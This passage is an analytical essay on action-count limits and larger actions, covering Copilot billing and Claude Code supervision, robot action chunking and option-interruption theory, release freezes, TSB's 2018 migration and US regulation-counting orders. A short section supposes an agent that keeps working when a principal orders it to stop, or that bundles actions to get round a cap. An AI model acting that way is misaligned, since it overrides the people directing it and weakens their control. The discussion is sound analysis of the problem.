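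So the longest turns nearly doubled without a charge per prompt, and longer Copilot sessions would not by themselves be evidence that GitHub's charge had an effect. Better models do not fully explain the increase, because turn length rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. In the same post, Anthropic reports that the longest turns had shortened somewhat since mid-January. The possible reasons it gives include that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from hobby projects over the holidays to more narrowly defined tasks at work. A change in who uses a product, or what they use it for, can therefore lengthen or shorten the longest turns even if nobody responds to a price.

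Claude Code users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar range, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the shift may come from the default settings, which require approval until the user changes them. If Copilot's users changed in the same way, they came to rely more on the kind of correction that Copilot billed as a request.

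A fall in corrections at Copilot wouldn't by itself show that the charge per request caused it. Anthropic's staff weren't charged per correction, yet their average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The amount of work in one prompt also depends on who writes it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a prompt set off around ten actions on average. The average was about five for users whom a model rated as novices at the task and about 12 for those it rated as experts. If experts became a larger share of Copilot's customers, that would also have made the average request larger.

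GitHub could separate these explanations better than outsiders, because it records the length and token use of each agent session. Its announcements give no figures on how either changed under request billing. The monthly reset would make a good test, because allowances returned to full on the first of each month and models don't improve on a monthly cycle. If the charge led users to combine work, those running short of requests should have put more tasks into each session towards the end of the month and fewer after the reset. They should also have steered less as their allowance ran down.

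Another comparison is possible because on June 1, 2026, monthly subscribers began paying by the token, while some annual subscribers kept paying by the request. If the charge per request had led people to make fewer, larger requests, the monthly group should then have begun to split its work into more sessions and to steer more often, relative to the annual group. Better models would have affected both groups alike. GitHub would have to compare the number of tasks and steering comments per session as well as total tokens, since people who pay by the token may use Copilot less. It would also have to account for annual subscribers who chose to switch, and for the higher multipliers it imposed on the annual group the same day, which made each request more expensive.

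## Robots that carry out long action sequences before looking again

Robot engineers combine movements because the model that chooses them answers slowly. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the lemon" and outputs movements for a robot. *DREAM-Chunk* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its models took more than 100 milliseconds per answer, while a robot arm may need a new target position every 50 milliseconds. If an answer takes 300 milliseconds, computing speed limits the model to about three decisions a second, even though no rule does. The arm needs 20 targets in that second, so each answer has to contain at least six movements to keep the arm going.

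Roboticists call such a sequence an action chunk. The prediction horizon is the number of movements the model plans from one set of images. The execution horizon is the number the robot carries out before it switches to a plan based on newer images. A robot might plan 20 movements, carry out five and discard the rest. The execution horizon corresponds to action size in the earlier cases, because it determines how much happens between checkpoints.

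### Planning one second ahead

In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (2026) studied both horizons with moving objects. They tested Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on two simulated benchmarks and on a real robot arm. The arm had to put a cylinder into a cup that someone was pulling along on a rope, grasp a rolling can, and pick a red cube from a conveyor belt carrying three cubes. For the main conveyor tests, the researchers combined three belt speeds (0, 2.5 and 5 centimetres a second) with three positions of the red cube and ran five trials of each combination, 45 in all. Comparisons between methods used only 15 to 20 trials per setting.

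To vary the prediction horizon, the team trained a separate version of the model for each length and tested it in simulation. The best length was one second on both benchmarks, which meant 25 movements on one and 30 on the other. With longer plans, the robot kept carrying out movements aimed at where the object had been. In *VLA Knows Its Limits*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason inside π0.5. All the movements in a sequence draw on the same parts of the image with nearly the same weight, so the late ones depend on an old view as much as the early ones do. One second is probably not a general rule, since a plan would stay usable for longer if the object moved more slowly.

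### When looking again doesn't help

In the conveyor tests, the robot did not always do best with the shortest execution horizon, so outdated images can't be the only problem. Li and colleagues compared two versions of the model, one trained on the task for 1,000 updates and the other for 5,000, both with plans of 20 movements. The 1,000-update version did best when it carried out 5 movements before looking again, and succeeded in 71% of trials. The 5,000-update version did best with 15, and succeeded in 67%. With 45 trials, each rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

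Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the 5,000-update version barely moving the arm at the start of each sequence. If a new plan replaces the old one after 5 movements, the camera image has hardly changed, so the model outputs the same slow start again and the arm never picks up speed. The timings fit this explanation. In successful trials, the 5,000-update version needed 61 model calls and 15.1 seconds with 5 movements per call, compared with 12 calls and 8.6 seconds with 15. It therefore made about 305 movements instead of 180 to do the same task.

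Looking again also takes time if the arm waits for the next plan. With 10 movements per plan, policies that paused to compute succeeded in 20% of trials, while methods that computed the next plan while carrying out the current one succeeded in 60–75%. These methods differ in other ways too, but one model that Li and colleagues ran both ways rose from 20% to at least 60% when it computed during movement. If each plan takes 0.3 seconds to compute and each movement takes 0.05, a waiting arm stands still for 38% of the time with 10 movements per plan and for 55% with 5. On the fast belt, the cube travels 1.5 centimetres during every wait.

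Computing while moving can also make the arm jump, because the new plan may start some distance from where the old one has brought it. Responding faster didn't solve this. A method that delivered its first movement in about 0.1 seconds did no better overall than one that took about 0.33 seconds but joined each plan smoothly to the last. Carrying out the same movements faster helped much more. On the fast belt, the best method succeeded in 2 of 15 trials at 20 movements a second and in 14 of 15 at 30. The robot can still make the same number of movements between looks, because the sequence takes less time and the cube moves less before it ends.

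Wang and colleagues describe the balance with a simple model. Suppose a task takes L movements and the robot carries out e of them per plan, so it uses L/e plans. Each change of plan costs c in lost performance, and each sequence drifts from what an expert would have done by k·e·log e, where k measures how fast the drift grows. The total loss is

(L/e)(c + k·e·log e) = L(c/e + k·log e),

which is smallest at e = c/k, apart from rounding to a whole number of movements within the prediction horizon. As in Harris's formula for purchase orders, a higher fixed cost per action favours larger actions, although here doubling the cost doubles the best size instead of raising it by 41%. The particular form of the drift is an assumption, and Wang and colleagues use the formula only to show that a best length can exist. Their tests with π0.5 on another simulated benchmark do show success rising and then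 falling as the execution horizon grows.

A robot could vary the length of its action sequences so that it looks again only when it needs to. Li and colleagues tried a method that generates 20 candidate sequences and looks again sooner when they differ. It never beat the best fixed length, and it doubled the time per answer to 0.285 seconds. Differences between candidates are also a poor signal. Candidates may differ because several movements are equally good, and they may match when the model is confident but the cube is about to move away. Wang and colleagues had more success with a method that estimates the length from the model's internal weights and adds almost no computing time.

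### Memory can replace commitment

Long sequences also help robots on tasks where nothing moves by itself. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this benefit to the robots' short memory. ("Open-loop" means carrying out movements without using new images.) They trained robots to imitate people, whose next movement often depends on what they did earlier. For example, a person may pause before inserting a table leg. A robot that remembers only two images can't tell how long it has paused, so it may start the pause again each time it looks.

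To test this, Zeng and colleagues changed the demonstrator on four simulated tasks, including furniture assembly and fitting gears. Robots that learned from people did best when they carried out a moderate number of actions before looking again. Other robots learned from a program whose movements depended only on what the robot could also see, and they did best when they looked again after every action. When the researchers added pauses, hidden plans and repeated adjustments to the furniture program, the advantage of longer sequences returned.

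They also gave the robots more memory, which made looking often useful even after training on human demonstrations. The table shows success over 20 trials on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag.

| Task | Images remembered | New plan every 2 movements | Every 4 | Every 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
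| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

With 20 trials, the gap between 75% and 90% could be due to chance. The reversal is more convincing because it appears in both tasks and the simulations show the same shift towards shorter sequences. More memory isn't always better, since most results fell again with 12 images, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra training data that longer inputs require.

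An older explanation is that frequent decisions let small errors build up until the robot reaches situations it wasn't trained on. Zeng and colleagues found some support for this when they had only 100 demonstrations, but with 200 or more, further data and corrections shifted the best sequence length only slightly. Zeng and colleagues' own account might also explain the slow starts that Li and colleagues reported, because π0.5 chose its movements from the current images alone. If so, a longer memory would fix the problem by letting the robot look often and still finish what it had begun.

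### The interruption theorem

These results seem to conflict with a theorem in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved that stopping a multi-step action whenever a better continuation is available never lowers the expected reward. The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, in which an agent observes the state of the world, takes a step and receives a reward. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the step. A multi-step action, which they call an option, has rules for choosing steps and for when to stop. When one option ends, the agent's policy selects another.

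Let x be the current state and o the option under way. Q(x, o) is the expected future reward if the agent finishes o and then follows its policy. V(x) is the expected future reward if it stops now and lets the policy choose afresh, so V(x) is the average of Q(x, o′) over the options o′, weighted by the probability that the policy chooses each one. The agent interrupts o only in states where

Q(x, o) < V(x).

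With interruptions, the expected reward V′(x) is at least V(x) in every state x, and it is larger wherever the agent has some chance of reaching a state in which it interrupts.

For the proof, suppose first that the agent may interrupt only its current option and then goes back to behaving as before. Nothing changes until it interrupts, and then it exchanges Q(x, o) for the larger V(x), so on average it can't do worse. The same argument applies to the next option, and so on. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent that travels from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps to reach its goal. If it may turn towards the next landmark before reaching the current one, it takes 474. The shortest route takes 425.

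The theorem requires the agent to know where V(x) exceeds Q(x, o). The rules of the world and the reward must stay the same. Comparing and switching must carry no penalty, and the world must not change while the agent does them. Sutton and colleagues call the improvement "nearly free" because the comparison takes little computation once the agent has worked out the values.

Li and colleagues' robots meet none of these conditions except the fixed rules and reward. The model imitates demonstrations and doesn't estimate Q or V, so it may replace a good plan with a worse one. Switching plans causes either a pause or a jump in the robot's motion, and the cube keeps moving while the model computes. A single image also omits part of the state, such as the cube's speed. More frequent checkpoints therefore help a robot only if checking causes little disruption and the new decision is better than the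 old one.

Chen and colleagues cut the time for each check to less than 10 milliseconds by separating checking from planning. Their robot generates several candidate sequences at once, and a small model predicts what should happen under each. After every movement, the robot compares the new images with the predictions and continues with the sequence whose prediction fits best. On a precise insertion task in which something disturbed the robot, the success rate rose from 10% to 65%. The robot can switch only to a sequence it has already generated, so it still needs a full new plan if none of them suits the situation.

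### A price on switching

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) penalizes the agent by η each time it ends an option. The penalty averages η/d per step for an option that lasts d steps on average, so the agent has a reason to prefer long options. It should switch only where Q(x, o) + η < V(x), where Q(x, o) is the value of continuing the current option and V(x) is the value of choosing afresh. If continuing is worth 10 and a fresh choice 12, the agent switches when η is 1 but carries on when η is 3. GitHub's charge for each steering comment worked in the same way, since a correction had to be worth more to the user than the request it used up.

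In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) point out that without a penalty for switching options, agents that learn their own options may switch at almost every step, while too high a penalty can keep them from changing course when they should. They propose a penalty equal to the amount by which the current option beats the best alternative, falling to zero when an alternative is at least as good. They tested it in Pinball, a simulated navigation task, by moving the target after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, agents with the variable penalty succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed penalty, each averaged over ten training runs.

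### A moving cube and a new order

Moving the target resembles a redirect order, but Ammoura and colleagues' agents learned of the change through their rewards. An order from a principal, the person or organization an agent works for, might not change the agent's reward, and the interruption rule compares futures by that reward alone. If the order is to abandon work that still scores well, Q(x, o) stays above V(x), and an agent following the rule carries on, however often it checks. A moving cube doesn't create this conflict, because the robot has to follow the cube to succeed.

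Engineers chose the length of the sequences or the method that set it. No robot lengthened its sequences to keep its output up under a limit. The experiments therefore measure the effect of long sequences on performance, but they don't show whether an agent ordered to limit its number of actions would adopt them.

Frequent checkpoints are also less of a burden for stop orders than for new plans, because most of the burden comes from running the large model, and a program can check for a stop signal without it. Li and colleagues' robot already had a separate control program that ran 100 times a second and limited sudden changes of position. A similar program could halt the arm in the middle of a 15-movement sequence, although its designer would have to decide what the arm should do with a cube it was already holding.

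## Software teams with few release dates

A software team usually gives its users a whole release at once, whereas a robot arm can stop partway through a sequence of movements. A release replaces the running version of a program with a new one that contains one or more changes, such as a new feature or a bug fix. If the new version fails, the team can roll back to the previous one.

Many organizations limit how often their teams may release software. A shop may freeze releases in the weeks before Christmas, and a bank may allow them on one weekend a month. Others have a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists who meet regularly to decide which changes may go ahead. Programmers keep working between these dates, so finished changes go out together at the next opportunity. If a team finishes 50 changes a month whatever the rule, going from 50 releases a month to one has an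 offset share of 100%. The board also has less time for each change. If it reviews 50 changes in a one-hour meeting, it has 72 seconds for each.

### Google's halts on releases

Google limits releases according to how often a service fails. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the rule for an invented online game. If the game has to answer 99.9% of requests successfully and receives a million requests in four weeks, it has an "error budget" of 1,000 failures. When failures over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team releases only security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target. Thurgood's reason is that changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages.

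Over a year, such halts limit how often a team can release. More changes pile up during a halt if the programmers keep writing features, as they may when a company-wide network problem used up the budget. If a fault in their own code used it up, the policy requires them to work on reliability, so they write fewer new features.

Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a drastic last resort. As one alternative, it suggests an explicit agreement to spend more time on reliability and less on features. Programmers then write fewer features, so fewer are waiting at the next release.

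A freeze can last for weeks. In a scenario from Google Cloud, a service has a 50% outage for an hour and nobody can find the cause. After a week, the engineers pause feature releases until the outage drops out of the 30-day measurement period, about 23 days later. A team that kept finishing three features per working day during the pause would have about 50 waiting by its end. Thurgood's policy leaves the size of the next release to the team's ordinary release rules.

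### Fifty changes in one release

Suppose each change has a 2% chance of breaking the service, independently of the others. A release of n changes then fails with probability 1 − 0.98^n. The table compares three ways to release 50 changes, assuming the team rolls back every failed release in full.

| Changes per release | Number of releases | Chance that a release fails | Failed releases, on average | Sound changes rolled back, on average |
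|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 18% | 0.9 | 8 |
| 50 | 1 | 64% | 0.6 | 31 |

On average, one change in 50 is faulty in every row, so bundling doesn't create faults. It slightly lowers the number of failed releases, because two faults in the same release cause only one failure. But rolling back a larger release removes more good work. If one change in a release of 50 is faulty, rolling back also removes the other 49, which may include a repair that users badly need.

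A team that rolls back a release of one change knows which change to repair, but after a release of 50 it has to search, because it sees the results only once all the changes are running. An AI agent that writes many calls into one script also sees the results only once the whole script is running. If the changes also work separately, the team can test half of them, keep the half that contains the fault, and repeat. This finds a single fault in at most six rounds. But in about four out of ten failed releases of this size, more than one change is faulty, so repairing the first fault doesn't restore the service. Other faults appear only when two particular changes run together, and 50 changes form 1,225 pairs.

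Rolling back also becomes harder with time. Programmers base their next changes on the version in use, so later work may rely on a function that the bundle introduced or a data format that it changed. If the team finds a fault two weeks after the release, it can't restore the old version without also removing the later work. The old version may also be unable to read records that customers have created since. These problems can follow a release of one change, but later work is more likely to depend on some part of a larger release.

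A team that releases 50 changes at once can give each its own switch. It can then turn off one change and leave the other 49 running, though a switch doesn't help with records already saved in a new format.

### What the DORA surveys found

Much of the evidence on release habits comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google Cloud research programme that surveys software professionals. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 people, collected between June 13 and July 21, 2025, and on 78 interviews. DORA recruited through blog posts, emails and social media, then added people from a survey panel to reach underrepresented groups, so the sample isn't random. Respondents described the main application they worked on. About 24% said their team released it less than once a month, and 16% said several times a day.

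Gene Kim recalls in the report's foreword that the 2013 research from which DORA grew already linked reliability to smaller and much more frequent releases. In 2019, DORA's researchers found that teams that needed outside approval from a board or a senior manager released more slowly, and found no sign that their releases failed less often.

These findings don't establish that releasing more often makes software more reliable. One of DORA's two measures of instability is the change fail rate, the share of releases that need immediate repair. In the example above, two teams make equally good changes, but the team that releases one at a time has a change fail rate of 2%, and the team that releases 50 at a time has a rate of 64%. Counting failures per release therefore creates some link between large releases and failed ones. Failed releases may also lead to infrequent ones, because a team whose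 releases often go wrong has reason to make fewer. Kim recalls when releases were so disruptive that teams dared to make only one a year.

The lack of benefit from outside approval is harder to explain by the counting method alone. If approval boards caught many faults without changing the size of releases, their teams should have had fewer failed releases. But organizations may impose boards on their riskiest systems, which could hide a benefit. A board could also show no net effect if it caught faults but led teams to make larger releases.

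DORA also sorted the 2025 respondents into seven groups with similar answers. Two of them, together about 40% of the sample, combined fast delivery with stable software, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. Among the slow teams, one group (15% of respondents) had stable software and little burnout, while another (7%) had highly unstable software.

### AI tools and larger changes

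In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% rise in instability and a 1.5% fall in throughput, its measure of how quickly changes reach users. It suspected that larger batches were part of the reason. AI tools help programmers write a lot of code quickly, and large changes are harder to review.

The 2025 survey found that throughput now rose with AI adoption, but so did instability. DORA measured adoption by how much respondents relied on AI, how much they trusted it and how often they turned to it when they had a problem. It compared people in otherwise similar circumstances. DORA described its results as effects of AI in 2024 but as comparisons in 2025, because a survey taken at one moment can't establish cause. The adoption and instability figures are also self-reported.

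DORA found no evidence that AI adoption weakened the link between instability and burnout or worse product performance. The test addressed some people's argument that instability matters less if AI also makes repairs faster.

The 2025 survey also measured batch size by the lines of code in the latest change, the number of changes per release and the time one task takes. Among teams with smaller batches, AI adoption was associated with a larger gain in product performance and less friction at work, but a slightly smaller gain in individual effectiveness. DORA reports no such difference for instability. The survey therefore gives other reasons to favor small batches, but it does not confirm that large batches explain why heavier users of AI have less stable software.

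Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports measurements from 2026 that don't rely on survey answers. Faros sells software for tracking engineering work, and its data cover 22,000 developers. Pull request size had grown by 51.3%, and production incidents per pull request by 242.7%. If risk rose in proportion to size, larger pull requests would explain only a 51% increase in incidents per pull request. To explain the whole rise, risk would have to grow with roughly the cube of size. Weaker review is another possible cause, since 31% more pull requests were merged without any review.

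In 2026 DORA also published a report on the financial return from AI tools. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) says the report describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months, followed by a rise. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), the report also warns that testing and change approval become bottlenecks once programmers produce code much faster. A weekly approval meeting then becomes a tighter limit even though the rule hasn't changed, because if programmers finish twice as many changes, the board has to consider twice as many at each meeting or leave some waiting.

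### The case for fewer releases

A team with a month between releases can test each release more fully. Testers can run the whole program for days and simulate a realistic number of users, and specialists can read the riskiest changes. If this halves the chance that a change is faulty, from 2% to 1%, a release of 50 changes still fails about 40% of the time, but users encounter half as many faults. They also experience an average of 0.4 failed releases per 50 changes, compared with one if the team releases each change separately without the extra testing.

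The large release then causes less total downtime unless its failures last more than about 2.5 times as long as a small release's. A team that can roll back within minutes may well stay below that ratio. Its users get their service back quickly but wait longer for the 50 changes, a trade-off that may suit a hospital or a payment system.

This argument depends on the extra month producing better tests. Reviewers who receive 50 changes at once may read each one less carefully, and DORA suspects this happens with large batches of code. The team could also test each change for a month and release them one at a time, but it would then have to check that every combination it releases works.

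Each release also has a fixed cost, like a purchase order in Harris's formula. Nurses may need training for each new version of a hospital system, and a regulator may have to certify each new version of aircraft software. Such costs favour fewer releases even if no release ever fails.

Some changes also have to ship together. If a team changes how a database stores addresses, every program that reads them has to change too. The team can often split the work by first releasing programs that understand both formats, but this takes extra effort, and the team has to maintain both formats for a while. Replacing everything at once becomes more tempting as the system gets larger.

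### TSB's single weekend in April 2018

The British bank TSB made its main switch to a new computer platform on the weekend of April 20–22, 2018. It made a single large switch because of a deadline and its own design choices, not because anyone had limited the number of moves. The case therefore illustrates only the danger of a very large action.

TSB had been using the systems of its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, it planned to move customers to a version of its own banking platform. TSB expected the move to save £160 million a year, Computer Weekly reported. Each month of delay cost about £13 million in expected savings. TSB had first aimed to switch in November 2017 and already postponed once.

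*TSB Bank plc* (2022), the Financial Conduct Authority's notice on the case, describes the new version as unproven, heavily customized and dependent on many outside suppliers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final notice from PRA to TSB Bank* says no major British bank had undertaken a migration this large and complex before. TSB planned to do it in a "predominantly single migration event".

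After the switch, up to 1.9 million customers couldn't bank online, some for several weeks, and fraud attacks surged. *TSB board lacked common sense before IT meltdown* puts the cost to TSB at £330 million, equal to about two years of the expected savings. The two regulators later fined the bank about £48 million, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank*.

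TSB repaired the new platform while customers were using it instead of returning to Lloyds' systems. Going back would have meant another large migration with its own risks, moving some five million customer records again along with every payment and change of address since the weekend. In that respect, the switch was close to an indivisible action.

A gradual move would have made it easier to retreat. If TSB had started with 100,000 customers, a failure would have affected 2% of its customers, and TSB could have stopped there with the rest still on Lloyds' systems. But it would have had to pay Lloyds for longer and keep two platforms consistent with each other. A first group that small might not have revealed faults that appear only under a heavy load, although later, larger groups could have revealed them before everyone had moved.

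An independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB published on November 19, 2019, found that the bank had not given enough thought to whether a largely single switch was the right choice or what risks it carried, Tech Monitor reported. TSB replied that it had migrated in stages, moving cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app first, then important internal systems, and customer data in the main event. Those stages let TSB look for faults in one system at a time. But they divided the work by system instead of by customer, so the last stage still exposed most customers to the new platform at once.

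The single switch should also have given TSB the main advantage of a rare release, which is time to test. TSB says it spent more than four years on detailed planning and testing. Even so, the review called the testing flawed and found that TSB had reached its defect figure only by leaving out several major categories. Finextra's *TSB and Banco Sabadell slammed in meltdown post-mortem* reports that the review blamed a decision not to test a backup data centre. Better testing might have prevented the failure even with a single switch. The size of the switch therefore better explains why so many customers suffered and why TSB couldn't easily go back than why the platform failed.

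The Prudential Regulation Authority also issued a notice against TSB's chief information officer. According to the law firm Freshfields, one criticism was that he did not adequately reassess the migration plans as the project went on. If TSB had moved its customers in groups, he could have reassessed the plans after each group moved, using evidence from real customers.

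## US orders that count regulations

For much of the time since 2017, US government agencies have had a limit on the number of new regulations they can issue. Two orders by President Donald Trump tie each new regulation to the repeal of old ones, two under the first order and ten under the second. An agency can reduce the number of repeals it needs by putting more into each new regulation.

### How an agency makes a rule

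Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which fills them in with binding regulations, or rules. The agency first publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official daily publication, and invites comments. It must consider the comments before publishing the final rule. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews significant rules at both stages.

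Agencies largely decide how much goes into one rule. The law professors Jennifer Nou and Edward Stiglitz point out in *Regulatory Bundling* (2019) that the Administrative Procedure Act defines a rule as "the whole or a part" of an agency statement. The EPA, for example, first planned to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act in one rule. After a change of president, it issued four. In one, it found that carbon dioxide endangers the public. In another, it set limits for cars and light trucks. The other two dealt with permits for factories, power plants and other fixed sources.

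### Two repeals for each new rule, then ten

Trump signed Executive Order 13771, *Reducing Regulation and Controlling Regulatory Costs* (2017), on January 30, 2017. An agency that proposed or issued a new regulation had to identify at least two existing ones to repeal. The order also required the total savings from repeals to at least equal the total cost of new regulations in the 2017 fiscal year, and it gave each agency a yearly cost allowance from 2018. President Joe Biden revoked the order on January 20, 2021.

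Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed on January 31, 2025, raised the number of repeals required for each new regulation to ten. Net costs for the 2025 fiscal year had to be "significantly less than zero", and yearly cost allowances returned in 2026. The new order also covers independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which were exempt from the earlier one. Both orders have exceptions, including one for national security.

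Suppose an agency plans six new requirements that each cost businesses $20 million. Under the 2025 order, the agency needs 60 repeals if it issues them as six rules, but only ten if it combines them into one. Either way, the repeals have to save more than $120 million, so bundling lowers the number of repeals but not the required savings. However, the cost limit is only as reliable as the agency's estimates, and some costs are hard to express in dollars.

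### What counts as one regulation

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, explained how to count regulatory actions in *Guidance Implementing Executive Order 13771* (2017) and *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025). A significant final rule or guidance document with total costs above zero counts as one action, however many provisions it contains. A rule is significant if, for example, it affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, conflicts with another agency's work, or raises a novel legal question.

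Any final action that lowers costs can count as a repeal, even if it isn't significant. Examples include a revised guidance document or a shorter reporting form. An agency may offset one very large new rule with ten small changes, as long as the changes save at least as much as the rule costs. It may also keep surplus repeals for later years.

These definitions give agencies a reason to combine new requirements and split up repeals. In its 2025 guidance, OMB tells agencies not to combine "unlike regulatory provisions" to keep down the count of new regulations, or to break up a repeal to raise the count of repeals. OMB had already told agencies in 2017 not to bundle provisions that weren't logically connected, according to Nou and Stiglitz. Neither warning prevents an agency from putting many related requirements into one rule.

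An agency may also combine new requirements with relaxed ones. Suppose one change costs $30 million and a related one saves $40 million. If the agency issues them as two actions under the 2025 order, the first requires ten repeals and the second counts as one, so the agency is nine repeals short. If it issues them as one action, they save a net $10 million and generally count as a repeal, which leaves the agency one repeal ahead. OMB permits such combinations if the parts belong together, but OIRA can decide to count them separately.

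### Counting the subjects in a rule

To measure bundling, Nou and Stiglitz collected about 19,000 proposed and 41,000 final rules from the Federal Register for 2000 to 2017. They used software to filter out entries that were not binding rules. When a research assistant checked 130 of the remaining entries, 96% belonged in the dataset.

Agencies must list the subjects of each rule, using terms from a government thesaurus, and Nou and Stiglitz counted these subjects. The EPA's 2015 Clean Power Plan, which dealt with emissions from power plants, listed five subjects. A 2005 EPA rule listed 26. It dealt with waste from dye and pigment production, added chemicals to two official lists, and set standards for disposal on land.

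The number of subjects is a rough guide to how much a rule does. Mila Sohoni (2018), who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that a workplace safety rule with limits for 428 substances listed only five subjects. A rule on two substances might have listed the same five. The measure can also overcount, since an agency may list overlapping subjects such as "air transportation" and "air taxis". Nou and Stiglitz removed such overlaps in a second version and found the same overall pattern. Their measure is only weakly correlated with the length of a rule (0.26), though a long rule may treat one subject in detail.

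### More subjects per rule since 2000

The average number of subjects rose over the period, partly because agencies that usually list many subjects issued a larger share of all rules. Such a shift raises the average even if no agency changes how many subjects it lists. Nou and Stiglitz therefore also calculated the rise with each agency's share of rules fixed at its 2000 level.

| | Average subjects, first two years | Average subjects, last two years | Rise | Rise with agency shares fixed |
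|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rules | 4.03 | 4.8 | 19% | 11% |
| Final rules | 4.4 | 4.9 | 10% | 5% |

Roughly half of the rise came from changes in the mix of agencies. The rest was an increase of less than half a subject per rule over 17 years.

The number of subjects listed per rule varied much more between agencies than the average did over time. The EPA, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among the agencies that listed the most, while the Departments of Defense and Commerce averaged fewer than two. Final rules from executive agencies listed 4.8 subjects on average, compared with 3.8 for independent agencies. Nou and Stiglitz think OIRA's review of executive agencies is the most plausible explanation for this gap, but the two groups also administer different laws, and agencies may fill in the lists differently.

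Rules also gain subjects more often than they lose them between the proposal and the final version. The researchers matched almost 14,500 proposed rules with their final versions. The number of subjects stayed the same in 69%, rose in 25% and fell in 6%. Commenters may have raised issues that the agency then added, or won concessions on related matters. Staff may also list the subjects more carefully in the final version, which is legally binding.

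### Why agencies bundle

An agency has several reasons to bundle rules even when nobody counts them. One is that each rule requires some fixed work, such as setting up a public file and getting permission to start drafting. More fixed work per rule favours fewer, larger rules, just as a higher fixed cost per order favours fewer, larger orders in Harris's formula. Bundling saves less when the drafting team is short of time, because each added subject then takes staff away from other work.

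Bundling also helps people inside the agency agree. An economist who objects to one provision may accept it if the rule also deals with another problem she cares about. Members of a commission can also trade provisions before they vote. Outside groups may insist on a concession in the current rule because they don't trust the agency to make it later, when its leaders may have changed.

A bundle can also get a weak provision through review. Nou and Stiglitz give the example of a reporting requirement that costs $5 million and brings benefits of $1 million, so it fails a cost-benefit test by itself. If an agency combines it with a pollution limit that costs $50 million and brings benefits of $100 million, the whole rule costs $55 million, brings benefits of $101 million, and passes. Reviewers with little time may also overlook a minor provision in a long rule.

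Other parts of the review process encourage agencies to split rules. A rule that costs $150 million a year gets closer scrutiny than two that cost $75 million each, because the threshold is $100 million. Richard Belzer, who used to work at OIRA, stated in a court case that he had often seen agencies try to split rules to avoid this scrutiny. OIRA sometimes put the pieces back together. According to one of its former branch chiefs, the EPA also once informally agreed to submit any rule costing more than $25 million a year to OIRA. Pieces of a split rule that are too small to be significant on any ground also don't require repeals under either executive order.

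### Did the 2017 order cause more bundling?

Nou and Stiglitz expected the 2017 order to increase bundling, since an agency that bundled could regulate more for every two repeals. Their data don't show whether it did, because bundling had been rising since long before the order and the data end in 2017. But proposed rules listed fewer subjects around 2017, perhaps because of new staff or the change of administration. Final rules showed no such dip, though many had been in preparation for years.

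They also point out that bundling could backfire in the long run. Once an agency has repealed its minor old rules, it has to start repealing larger ones, and repealing a bundle it issued earlier counts as only one repeal.

A good way to test whether the 2017 order caused bundling is to compare executive agencies, which it covered, with independent agencies, which it did not. If it did, executive agencies should have put more into each rule after 2017 than independent agencies did, and the difference should have shrunk after the order's revocation in 2021. The effect should also be strongest for significant rules with costs, since other rules needed no repeals. Researchers would have to count the requirements in each rule instead of its subjects, or they would miss agencies that put more requirements under the same headings. They would also have to allow for Trump's appointees, who may have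 wanted fewer rules anyway.

Even if the order had caused the entire rise in subjects per rule, larger rules would have offset little of a large cut in the number of rules. If an agency halves the number of final rules it issues and each one covers 10% more subjects, the total number of subjects falls by 45% instead of 50%, so the larger rules offset 10% of the cut. That share could be higher if the agency also puts more requirements under each subject.

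### When a court finds one provision unlawful

When a court finds one provision of a rule unlawful, it usually asks whether the agency would have issued the rule without that provision and whether the remaining provisions would still work. If both are true, the unlawful provision is severable, and the court can remove it and leave the others in force. If not, the court may vacate (annul) the whole rule. An agency can add a severability clause to explain which parts should stand without the others, but Nou and Stiglitz report that few rules have one.

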